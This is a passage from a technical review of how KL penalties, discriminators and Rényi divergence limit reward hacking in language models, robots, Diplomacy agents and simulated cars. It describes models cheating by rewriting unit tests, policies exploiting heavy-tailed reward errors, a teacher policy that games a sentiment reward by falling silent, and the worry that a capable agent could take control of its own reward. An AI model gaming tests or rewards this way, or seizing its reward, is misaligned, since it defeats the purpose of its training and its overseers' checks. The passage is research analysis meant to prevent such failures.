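| Objects | KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Objects | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

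The rows with and without the KL penalty differ only in the coefficient, which is 0.01 with the penalty and 0 without it. The penalty kept image quality at or slightly above its original level, but it reduced the improvement in the text score by about a fifth and in the object score by about two fifths. All versions trained for the same number of steps on each task, so longer training with the penalty might recover some of this loss.

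GARDO tries to avoid this loss of score by penalizing only suspicious images. It ranks each image by the trained score and by two other scorers, and penalizes roughly the 10% whose trained score looks most inflated relative to the other two. It also resets the reference periodically and rewards variety among good images. It recovered all of the lost score, though on the object task its HPSv3 result was below that of the plain penalty. The method needs other scorers that don't share the main one's flaws.

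The penalty hurt performance most when the reward required a skill that the original model lacked. In a test of drawing the right number of objects, the strongest penalty mostly preserved the original model's inability to count. The model started at 28% accuracy and, after 2,000 steps, reached 77% without a penalty, 56% with a coefficient of 0.01 and 41% with 0.04. With ten objects, more than it had trained on, the three versions scored 28%, 27% and 9%.

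A KL penalty is easiest to justify when the reward comes from a learned model that is reliable only on familiar answers, and when the reference policy already does the task fairly well without exploiting the reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, which met both conditions, a tuned penalty prevented reward hacking in four of five runs. If a program checks the answer exactly, there is little exploitation to prevent, and the penalty can greatly reduce how much the model learns. If the program has a loophole, fixing it or removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data is likely to help more than increasing the penalty.

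## What happens when each field uses the other's method?

Both methods can work outside their usual field. A discriminator almost eliminated cheating in a small coding test where weak KL penalties had no useful effect. KL penalties toward human behavior have improved both agents that play the board game Diplomacy with people and simulated cars that drive among recorded traffic. The results seem to depend more on what the reference behavior contains and how much reward the policy loses by departing from it than on whether the policy controls text or movement.

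### A discriminator for language models

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train language models with VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), which closely resembles adversarial motion priors (AMP). Both methods build on an older technique, generative adversarial imitation learning, but VARL seems to have been developed separately, since the paper cites no work on motion priors. VARL combines a discriminator with an automatic check, whereas most of the earlier adversarial methods for language models that the paper describes use a discriminator because no such check is available.

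The policy and the discriminator start as copies of the same language model. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program checks whether each one passes.
2. A *feature map* converts the passing answers, and example answers to the same prompts, into the form that the discriminator receives. For bug fixes it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the code. For stories, another language model writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.
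3. The discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that each one is an example.
4. The program multiplies this probability by the result of the check, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, to get the reward.
5. It updates the policy to raise the reward, and the discriminator to tell examples from passing answers.

With an ideal discriminator, $D=1/(1+q)$, where $q$ is how common a type of answer is among the policy's passing answers, divided by how common it is among the examples. A type that is equally common in both earns 0.5, and one that the policy uses ten times as often earns 0.09. The average reward is then

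$$\text{pass rate}\times\Big(\frac12-\frac{\Delta}{4}\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the same bounded divergence that Mao and colleagues derived for image generators.

Damani and colleagues considered other ways to convert $D$ into a reward. One of them, $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$, would turn the second factor into the negative of a KL divergence. The average reward could then never be positive, and a policy whose answers differed from the examples could raise its average reward by failing the check more often.

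#### Bug fixes and stories

The first test used 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human-written fix. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with VARL raised the share of programs it repaired from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the unit tests alone. But the model trained only on the unit tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's. A model trained on the discriminator's score alone also made small edits but didn't repair more programs, so the discriminator evidently learned what human fixes look like but not whether a fix works.

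In the second test, a language model judge compared each generated story with a human's story from Reddit, and the generated story passed if the judge preferred it. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, as measured by a stronger judge not used in training. Training on the judge's choices alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of the stories from that method had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method.

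A KL penalty does little to discourage this sort of overuse. Suppose the reference uses an ominous tone as often as people do, and the policy uses it five times as often. A story with that tone then adds about $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, to the KL term. At a coefficient of 0.01, that subtracts 0.016 from a reward of 1. An ideal discriminator that received only the tone would cut the reward for the same story from 0.5 to 0.17.

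#### A test that the model can rewrite

The third test used Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code, where a model can pass by rewriting the test instead of solving the arithmetic problem. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on example answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which involved cheating. They then compared VARL with ordinary reinforcement learning at KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. With ordinary reinforcement learning, cheating stayed above 96% at all three coefficients. With VARL, it fell to 1%, and the share of problems the model actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on a test it could not cheat.

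The team thinks the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. But the token penalties add up to the KL over whole answers, so a simpler explanation is that the reference policy already cheats. If it cheats in 10% of its answers, a policy that always cheats is only 2.3 nats away, and the largest coefficient tested, 0.01, subtracts just 0.023 from a reward of 1. If the reference policy also solves 20% of the problems honestly, the coefficient would have to be about 0.3 before a policy that always cheats scored worse than the reference policy. The experiment shows that weak KL penalties fail here, but it didn't test a strong one.

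The discriminator was trained on the same flawed examples, but it changed the reward far more. When nearly all of the policy's passing answers are cheats, an ideal discriminator gives a cheat a score of about 0.09 and the rare honest pass a score close to 1. The cheat's score is low because cheats are ten times as common in the policy's answers as in the examples. Even if only 20% of honest attempts succeed, their average reward is about twice that of cheating. This fits the training record, in which cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back almost to zero.

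It is harder to explain why cheating fell so far below the 10% rate in the examples. If only 1% of the policy's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator should give a cheat a score of 0.91 and an honest pass 0.48, which would encourage more cheating. The model's cheats may have looked different from o4-mini's, so the real discriminator could still recognize them. The model may also have tried cheating too rarely by then for training to reinforce it. A discriminator might not remove an exploit so thoroughly in other settings where the examples contain it.

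#### Multiplying instead of adding

AMP adds its style reward to the task reward, while VARL multiplies the two. Damani and colleagues also tried adding them. This made little difference for bug fixes, but it worked much worse than multiplying in Countdown-Code.

Suppose the discriminator gives 0 to cheating and 0.5 to honest attempts, of which 20% pass. The average rewards are then:

| | Cheating | Honest attempts |
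|---|---|---|
| Added | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Multiplied | 0 | 0.1 |

If the discriminator's score is added to the task reward, honest attempts receive more reward than cheating only once the model solves more than half the problems, and by then it may have learned to cheat. If the two are multiplied, a cheat that the discriminator recognizes receives no reward. Bug fixes don't put the two rewards in conflict, because an edit can be both small and correct.

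AMP's weighted sum has the same weakness, since a large enough gain in task reward makes up for any loss of style reward. If AMP multiplied the two rewards, a robot dog that vibrated across the floor would earn no reward for its speed when the discriminator scored its movement 0.

Early in training, though, the product would probably be close to zero whatever a simulated body tried, because its random starting movements match the recordings poorly and do the task badly. VARL, by contrast, starts from a language model that already writes plausible answers, some of which pass.

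#### What VARL depends on

These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the cheating test used no human data. The result also depends on the feature map. When the discriminator received whole stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter and won fewer comparisons during training. Someone therefore has to decide which features of human writing matter, much as AMP's designers chose which features of a body's movement to compare.

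Training was also unstable enough to need several precautions. The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps, used a store of old answers as well as new ones, and stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reached 80%. AMP uses a similar store of old behavior. Damani and colleagues say that these precautions reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. They also kept a small KL penalty for the stories, because the model didn't train stably without one.

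### KL penalties in Diplomacy

Tirumala and colleagues had already applied KL penalties toward behavior priors in simulated bodies, but they learned those priors through reinforcement learning. For their Diplomacy agents, researchers at Meta instead used a network trained to imitate people, which is closer to a reference language model.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They all move at once and need one another's support to get ahead. In the *no-press* version, they can't talk. The rules determine the score exactly, so it has no errors for an agent to exploit. But an agent trained by *self-play*, against copies of itself, learns to score well among those copies, which is only a proxy for scoring well among people, who may cooperate differently.

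In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added the penalty to the search that an agent performs before each move. As in RLHF, the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence. With a weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much in games against copies of that network. With a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5% higher and predicted human moves better than search without a penalty. The comparison probably understates what human data contributed, because both kinds of search chose from up to 30 moves suggested by the imitation network.

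The penalty also gave the best predictions of human moves in chess, where the imitation network alone matched 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Adding search with a fairly strong penalty for departing from the network raised this to 54.3%, while search with a weaker penalty lowered it to 52.4%. Some optimization made the agent more human-like because good players plan ahead.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained two agents called Diplodocus through self-play, using the penalty throughout. They tested these and other agents in a mixed pool of programs, then entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The table gives average scores. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%.

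| Agent | How it trained | Among programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from scratch, no penalty | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Self-play from an imitation network, no penalty | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Against imitation networks, no penalty on its own moves | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 28% | 27% |

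DNVI is the closest equivalent to a language model trained without a KL penalty. It started from human play, drifted away during training, and ended up only slightly better than DORA, which trained without human data. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

BRBot makes the role of the penalty less clear. Nothing kept its moves close to human ones during training, but its opponents imitated people, and it averaged 23% in the tournament. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points, so as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the tournament alone doesn't clearly show a difference between BRBot and Diplodocus. Diplodocus usually picks its moves with a penalty weight of only 0.0001, but models the other players with weights of up to 0.1. Much of the benefit may come from expecting other players to act like people, and less from acting like a person. A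 KL penalty on a language model's answers only makes the model itself act more like a person.

### Driving with 30 minutes of human data

Driving is closer to locomotion because the policy controls a moving body and an incomplete reward allows a lot of strange behavior. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars by self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination. A car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene, but the reward had no terms for safe distances or traffic rules. The team deliberately omitted those terms so that the cars would learn such behavior from human data.

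The reference policy learned to imitate 30 minutes of driving recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The table shows how the cars did in 10,000 new scenes, where all the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

| Training | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Self-play, KL penalty | 76% | 9% | 15% |
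| Among replayed traffic, no penalty | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| Among replayed traffic, KL penalty | 73% | 12% | 11% |

The self-play policy without a penalty collided only 9% of the time when it drove among copies of itself. It had learned to drive among cars that behaved as it did, and its collision rate tripled in recorded traffic. The KL penalty cut its collision rate in recorded traffic by almost half. Training among replayed human traffic also helped, so as in Diplomacy, human data was useful both as a reference for the policy and as a source of behavior for the other agents.

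Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found subtler effects in a larger follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained on 20 billion simulated steps and added a penalty of 1 for collisions and for leaving the road. They varied the amount of human driving used to train the reference policy and again tested the cars among replayed traffic. A trip succeeded if the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

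| Human driving | Successful trips | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the KL penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the success rate barely changed, partly because the cars left the road more often. The reference policy may have caused this. In the earlier study, replaying the recorded drivers' estimated steering and acceleration took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, and stronger KL penalties made the trained policies leave the road more often.

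The success rate also hardly reflected a large difference in how the cars drove, a problem similar to that of the vibrating robot dog. Without the penalty, the cars finished in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with it. A discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives, so training rewarded rushing, which nobody had asked for. The cars without the penalty squeezed through narrow gaps, and 23% of their at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, the study's threshold for serious injury risk, compared with 2% for the cars with the penalty.

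Both driving projects put the reference first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the usual order in RLHF. The reversed penalty does little to prevent rare exploits, but it is large when a policy stops doing something people normally do. If a person would almost always keep a steady speed and the policy does so only 1% of the time, the divergence is about 4.6 nats at every step. The penalty therefore suits constant habits such as speed and following distance. The order may matter less elsewhere, since Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form was not critical in their games.

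Cornelisse and colleagues describe an earlier system, GIGAFLOW, that produced natural driving without human data by using nine individually tuned reward terms and varied simulation settings. This approach is much like the robot dog's hand-written penalties, and human data again has the advantage of needing less tuning. All of these tests were in simulation, and the replayed drivers could not react to the cars. On 200 especially difficult scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% even with the KL penalty.

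### A soccer robot without human references

The last case is a walking robot with a KL penalty but no human data. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) taught the small OP3 humanoid to play one-on-one soccer. They first used reinforcement learning to train one policy to score goals and another to get up from the ground. The getting-up policy learned from key poses in a hand-programmed routine. They then trained a new policy on the full game, with a KL penalty toward the scoring policy when the robot was upright and toward the getting-up policy when it was not.

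Without these references, a policy rewarded only for goals scored and conceded learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. With the full reward, which included a penalty for being on the ground and small rewards for moving forward and toward the ball, but still without the references, the policy got up and stood still. With both the references and the full reward, the robot learned to walk, turn, kick and defend, and could do so outside the simulator.

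Rolling to the ball looks like reward hacking, since it scores goals in a way that nobody wanted. But that test removed the extra reward terms as well as the KL penalty, so we can't attribute the prevention of rolling to the penalty alone. The policy that stood still is a fairer comparison. It had failed to discover that playing soccer would earn more reward, and it wasn't exploiting anything.

The weight of the KL penalty also fell to zero once the policy's expected reward passed a threshold. If rolling had earned more reward than walking, the penalty would not have stopped the policy from returning to rolling. The penalty seems to have worked mainly by leading the policy to a better solution that the reward already favored. It did not correct faults that the reward favored. Forceful steps and kicks broke the robot's knee gears, and leaning forward made it walk faster in simulation but fall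 over in reality, so the team added separate reward terms for both.

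## How can a policy exploit its reward while staying close to human data?

A policy can exploit its reward while staying close to its reference if a few rare answers have enormous scores, if the reference imitates people imperfectly, or if an exploit scores as well as doing the task properly. Robots that learn to match a commanded speed seem less vulnerable to these problems than language models, because their reward has a maximum and the recordings of human motion contain few exploits. This comparison is an inference from theory and separate experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

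### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It shows that how much a KL penalty protects depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve, as the normal distribution's does, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns.

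If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some policy earns as much average proxy reward as we like at a KL as close to zero as we like. To build one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scores above it to $c/t$. The average reward then rises by at least about $c$. The KL is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{p(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the base model's probability of scoring above $t$. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

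The table shows the KL in nats for $c=10$ and three kinds of tail. For the power-law tail, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it | Power law (heavy) | Exponential (light) | Normal (light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

Every row raises the average reward by at least about 10. In the last row, only one answer in 100,000 is an exploit and the rest are unchanged, so the true reward barely changes unless it is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

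If the reward errors have a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero.

Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Suppose a reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on others. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error in its favor. Selecting for high scores therefore yields answers of average quality, even though every distribution involved has light tails.

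The theorem shows that harmful policies exist near the base model, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both the reward and the KL grow. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under a fixed target, once the reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

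A bounded reward prevents this failure. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, a policy can raise its average reward above the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 nats. Ordinary exploits remain possible at a larger KL.

#### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling with 7 billion parameters and another with 1.4 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

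In a direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. The chat model would write that sequence with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

This is reassuring about two models, though a stronger search might find higher scores. It doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues' policies over-optimized their reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because errors and true quality are not independent. If so, light tails are not enough to make a KL penalty safe.

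#### Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with *Rényi divergence*:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\Big(\frac{P}{Q}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big],\qquad \alpha>1$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=2$ it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so it increases with the steep chi-squared penalty. In the power-law column above, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the three thresholds. It rises as the exploit gets rarer and more extreme, while the KL falls.

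The best policy also changes. Under a Rényi limit, it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to

$$\max(0,\;r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $t$ is now a cutoff that depends on the limit. At $\alpha=2$, an answer 100 points above the cutoff gets ten times the boost of one 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, it would get $e^{90}$ times the boost.

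Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence caps the gain in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed reward distributions, though their theorem doesn't cover power laws. At $\alpha=2$, Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared argument gives a cap whenever the reward has finite variance. Neither result shows that a gain in proxy reward is a real improvement.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a stronger one to compute the gold score. To make the tails heavy, it raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. But every run used the same coefficient, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL. The Rényi runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, which may explain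 part of the difference.

Another experiment left the scores unaltered but fed the policy's token IDs directly into a reward model that uses a different vocabulary. This attack can earn high scores for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and Rényi penalties reduced that tail. Reward models that look well behaved on ordinary text may therefore give extreme scores to text that an optimizer finds.

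#### Tails in a physics simulator

The speed term in Escontrela and colleagues' reward is largest when the robot dog exactly matches the commanded speed, so the robot would get almost no reward from this term if a simulator error flung it across the room. Bounded rewards of this kind should prevent catastrophic Goodhart in locomotion, although they didn't prevent the vibrating gait.

Other tasks have no such ceiling. *Hyper* (2024) describes standard benchmarks in the MuJoCo simulator that reward a body in proportion to its forward speed. If errors in simulating contact occasionally produced huge speeds, the reward could have a heavy tail. Comparing occupancy measures instead of actions wouldn't solve this, since Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy.

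Published measurements of reward tails in physics simulators are hard to find. The closest is probably *RAIL* (2017), which compares the tail risk of imitation policies on five MuJoCo tasks. That tail risk comes from rare bad runs, not the rare inflated rewards that catastrophic Goodhart depends on.

### An imitator is not the person it imitates

Developers want a policy to act like people they trust, but they can only keep it close to a model of how those people act. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the difference between the model and the people matters more as policies become more capable.

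Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, which guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Imitation training makes the KL from the person to the model small, and the penalty keeps the KL from the policy to the model small, but the KL from the policy to the person can still be infinite.

Suppose a teacher never insults a pupil, but a model of the teacher does in one reply out of 1,000. The KL from the teacher to the model is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the teacher, because it sometimes insults the pupil and the teacher never does.

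#### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of a person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the person well so far.
2. Choose an event that has never happened but is simple to describe.
3. Write a new program that copies the old one until that event, and afterward does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
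4. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favor either. The new one is only slightly longer.
5. The imitator must therefore give the new program some weight, which halves with each extra bit of length.

A policy can wait for the event and then pursue nearly maximal reward. Its total KL from the imitator is at most about the number of extra bits, even if the person being imitated would never behave that way.

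More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and in the theory their frequency falls more slowly than any computable rate. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They are mainly concerned about an agent capable enough to get maximal reward by taking control of the reward itself.

They also show that the choice of KL isn't the main problem. If the limit were on total variation distance, another common measure of difference, the policy would increase the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference copied the person perfectly.

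#### The teacher who stopped talking

An experiment tested for a similar effect in a real model, the open language model Mixtral. Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, except that a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with Mixtral as its reference, wrote the teacher's lines. The reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1 and summed over a 256-token episode.

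A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to restrain the policy once it found a high-scoring strategy or too strong for the policy to learn anything. The team instead built the policy so that its KL divergence over the whole episode could not exceed a set limit.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, each of which received a neutral reward of 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies, so silence produced a high total reward. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence, but less completely.

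GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model's teacher better than the 10-nat policies' teacher in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat policies' teacher in 88.7%. The team left out one of its four 10-nat policies, which had earned much less reward than the others.

The policy used most of its 20-nat KL budget in the first few turns. That budget averages less than 0.08 nats per token, which seems strict, but the reference predicts each turn from the conversation so far. After several empty turns, it therefore assigns a high probability to another, and staying silent adds almost no KL divergence. In longer episodes with the same 20-nat budget, an even larger share of the teacher's turns was empty.

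Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a 10-nat budget roughly allows a policy to settle on behavior that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often, so they guess, without having measured it, that the policy was further from human conversation than from Mixtral.

The reward also had an ordinary design fault, because it increased with the number of replies. The experiment shows that a tight KL budget can fail to stop a policy from exploiting such a fault, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. The paper acknowledges that its ideal imitator is unrealistic and that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theory. In particular, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning high reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple.

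#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

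If the set of models contains a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. In theory, the imitator's requests for help become rare over time.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. According to the paper, staying close to human behavior could also limit how far a system surpasses people.

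#### Robot imitators can be too confident

Imitators in robotics can have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks trained to imitate an expert by predicting a bell curve over its actions. The curve became extremely narrow in states far from the demonstrations, so the predictions were most confident where there was the least data to support them.

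For two bell curves, the KL includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the average commands of the policy and the imitator, and $\sigma_0$ is the width of the imitator's curve. A difference of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, and 5,000 nats if it is 0.001. The penalty then pulls the policy hard toward commands that may be poor, and training becomes slow and unstable.

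Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Policies then learned much better on locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. But a reference that is more uncertain in unfamiliar states also penalizes the policy less there, and Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on this weaker penalty. The change that helped the policies learn would probably also give them more room to exploit a faulty reward, though Rudner and colleagues didn't test this.

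AMP avoids part of this problem by comparing the policy with the recordings themselves. But its discriminator is still a learned network, so it can also be wrong about movements outside its training data.

### Answers with equal scores

When an honest answer and an exploit earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's odds between them, whatever the coefficient, as it does with pass-or-fail rewards. Rényi divergence has the same limitation, because its best policy also adjusts each answer's probability based only on its reward.

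#### What happens in training

Real training can move these odds, especially without a KL penalty. In a simple model with one problem and a separate adjustable number for each answer, gradient training changes the odds between two passing answers at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

where $V$ is the current pass rate. The more common answer gains on the other until the policy always passes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) finds that, in a similar model, the most common accepted solution eventually takes over completely. This favors honesty on problems that the model usually solves honestly, and cheating on those where it usually cheats.

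A weak KL penalty may not preserve the odds either. In small experiments, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model too simple to represent the best policy can collapse onto a few valid outputs.

Sharing weights across problems also affects how likely a policy is to exploit its reward, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. They found the same pattern with a version of GRPO and no KL penalty. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all problems accepted the same one. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

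In one experiment, two repairs to a faulty checker removed the same number of errors. Removing one wrong answer that every problem accepted left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing 64 scattered wrong answers left it with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The number of errors in a checker therefore poorly predicts how much harm they will do.

Some evidence comes from real but small language models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained coding models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty, rewarding them for passing standard tests that accept some wrong programs. In the main model family, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed a more thorough set of tests were actually wrong. The share of such rewarded failures didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the models already produced the same wrong outputs before this training.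 This is roughly what the formula for the best policy predicts, although Zhang labels the evidence about the cause exploratory.

By contrast, cheating grew sharply in some of Khalifa and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a particular wrong program passes a weak test on one task, while rewriting the test works on every task. They haven't checked this on either project's models.

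### Narrow recordings and broad text

When an exploit and the intended behavior score about equally well, the reference largely determines which one the policy learns. This was nearly the case for the robot dog, which earned only slightly more speed reward by vibrating than by walking.

The 4.5 seconds of dog recordings contain no vibration, so they give that gait almost no support. If a behavior prior fitted to them gave each vibrating command a hundredth of the probability that a vibrating policy gives it, the policy would be about 138 nats from the prior after one second at 30 commands a second. A language model that always cheats is only 4.4 nats from a reference that cheats in 1.2% of its answers, regardless of answer length. The robot figure is only an illustration, since Escontrela and colleagues used AMP instead of a KL penalty.

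AMP's penalty is bounded, but it was probably large enough to deter vibrating here. With AMP's weights, vibrating adds at most about 0.025 of speed reward per step. Under an ideal discriminator, moving from a perfect match to vibration would lose about 0.49 of weighted style reward.

A language model trained on internet text is a much broader reference. It has learned from flattery, padded essays, evasive replies and programs written only to pass a test. It therefore already gives many exploits some probability, and a few nats of KL divergence can be enough to make them common. Narrowing the reference can help with language models too, as it did when Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

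These observations suggest that the recordings protected against exploits partly because they covered so little behavior. If so, larger motion datasets may offer less protection. Belli and colleagues' clips include falling and getting up, for instance, so a robot rewarded only for staying low might learn to fall over repeatedly while still moving like a human. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same robot on narrow and broad recordings and comparing the exploits it learns.
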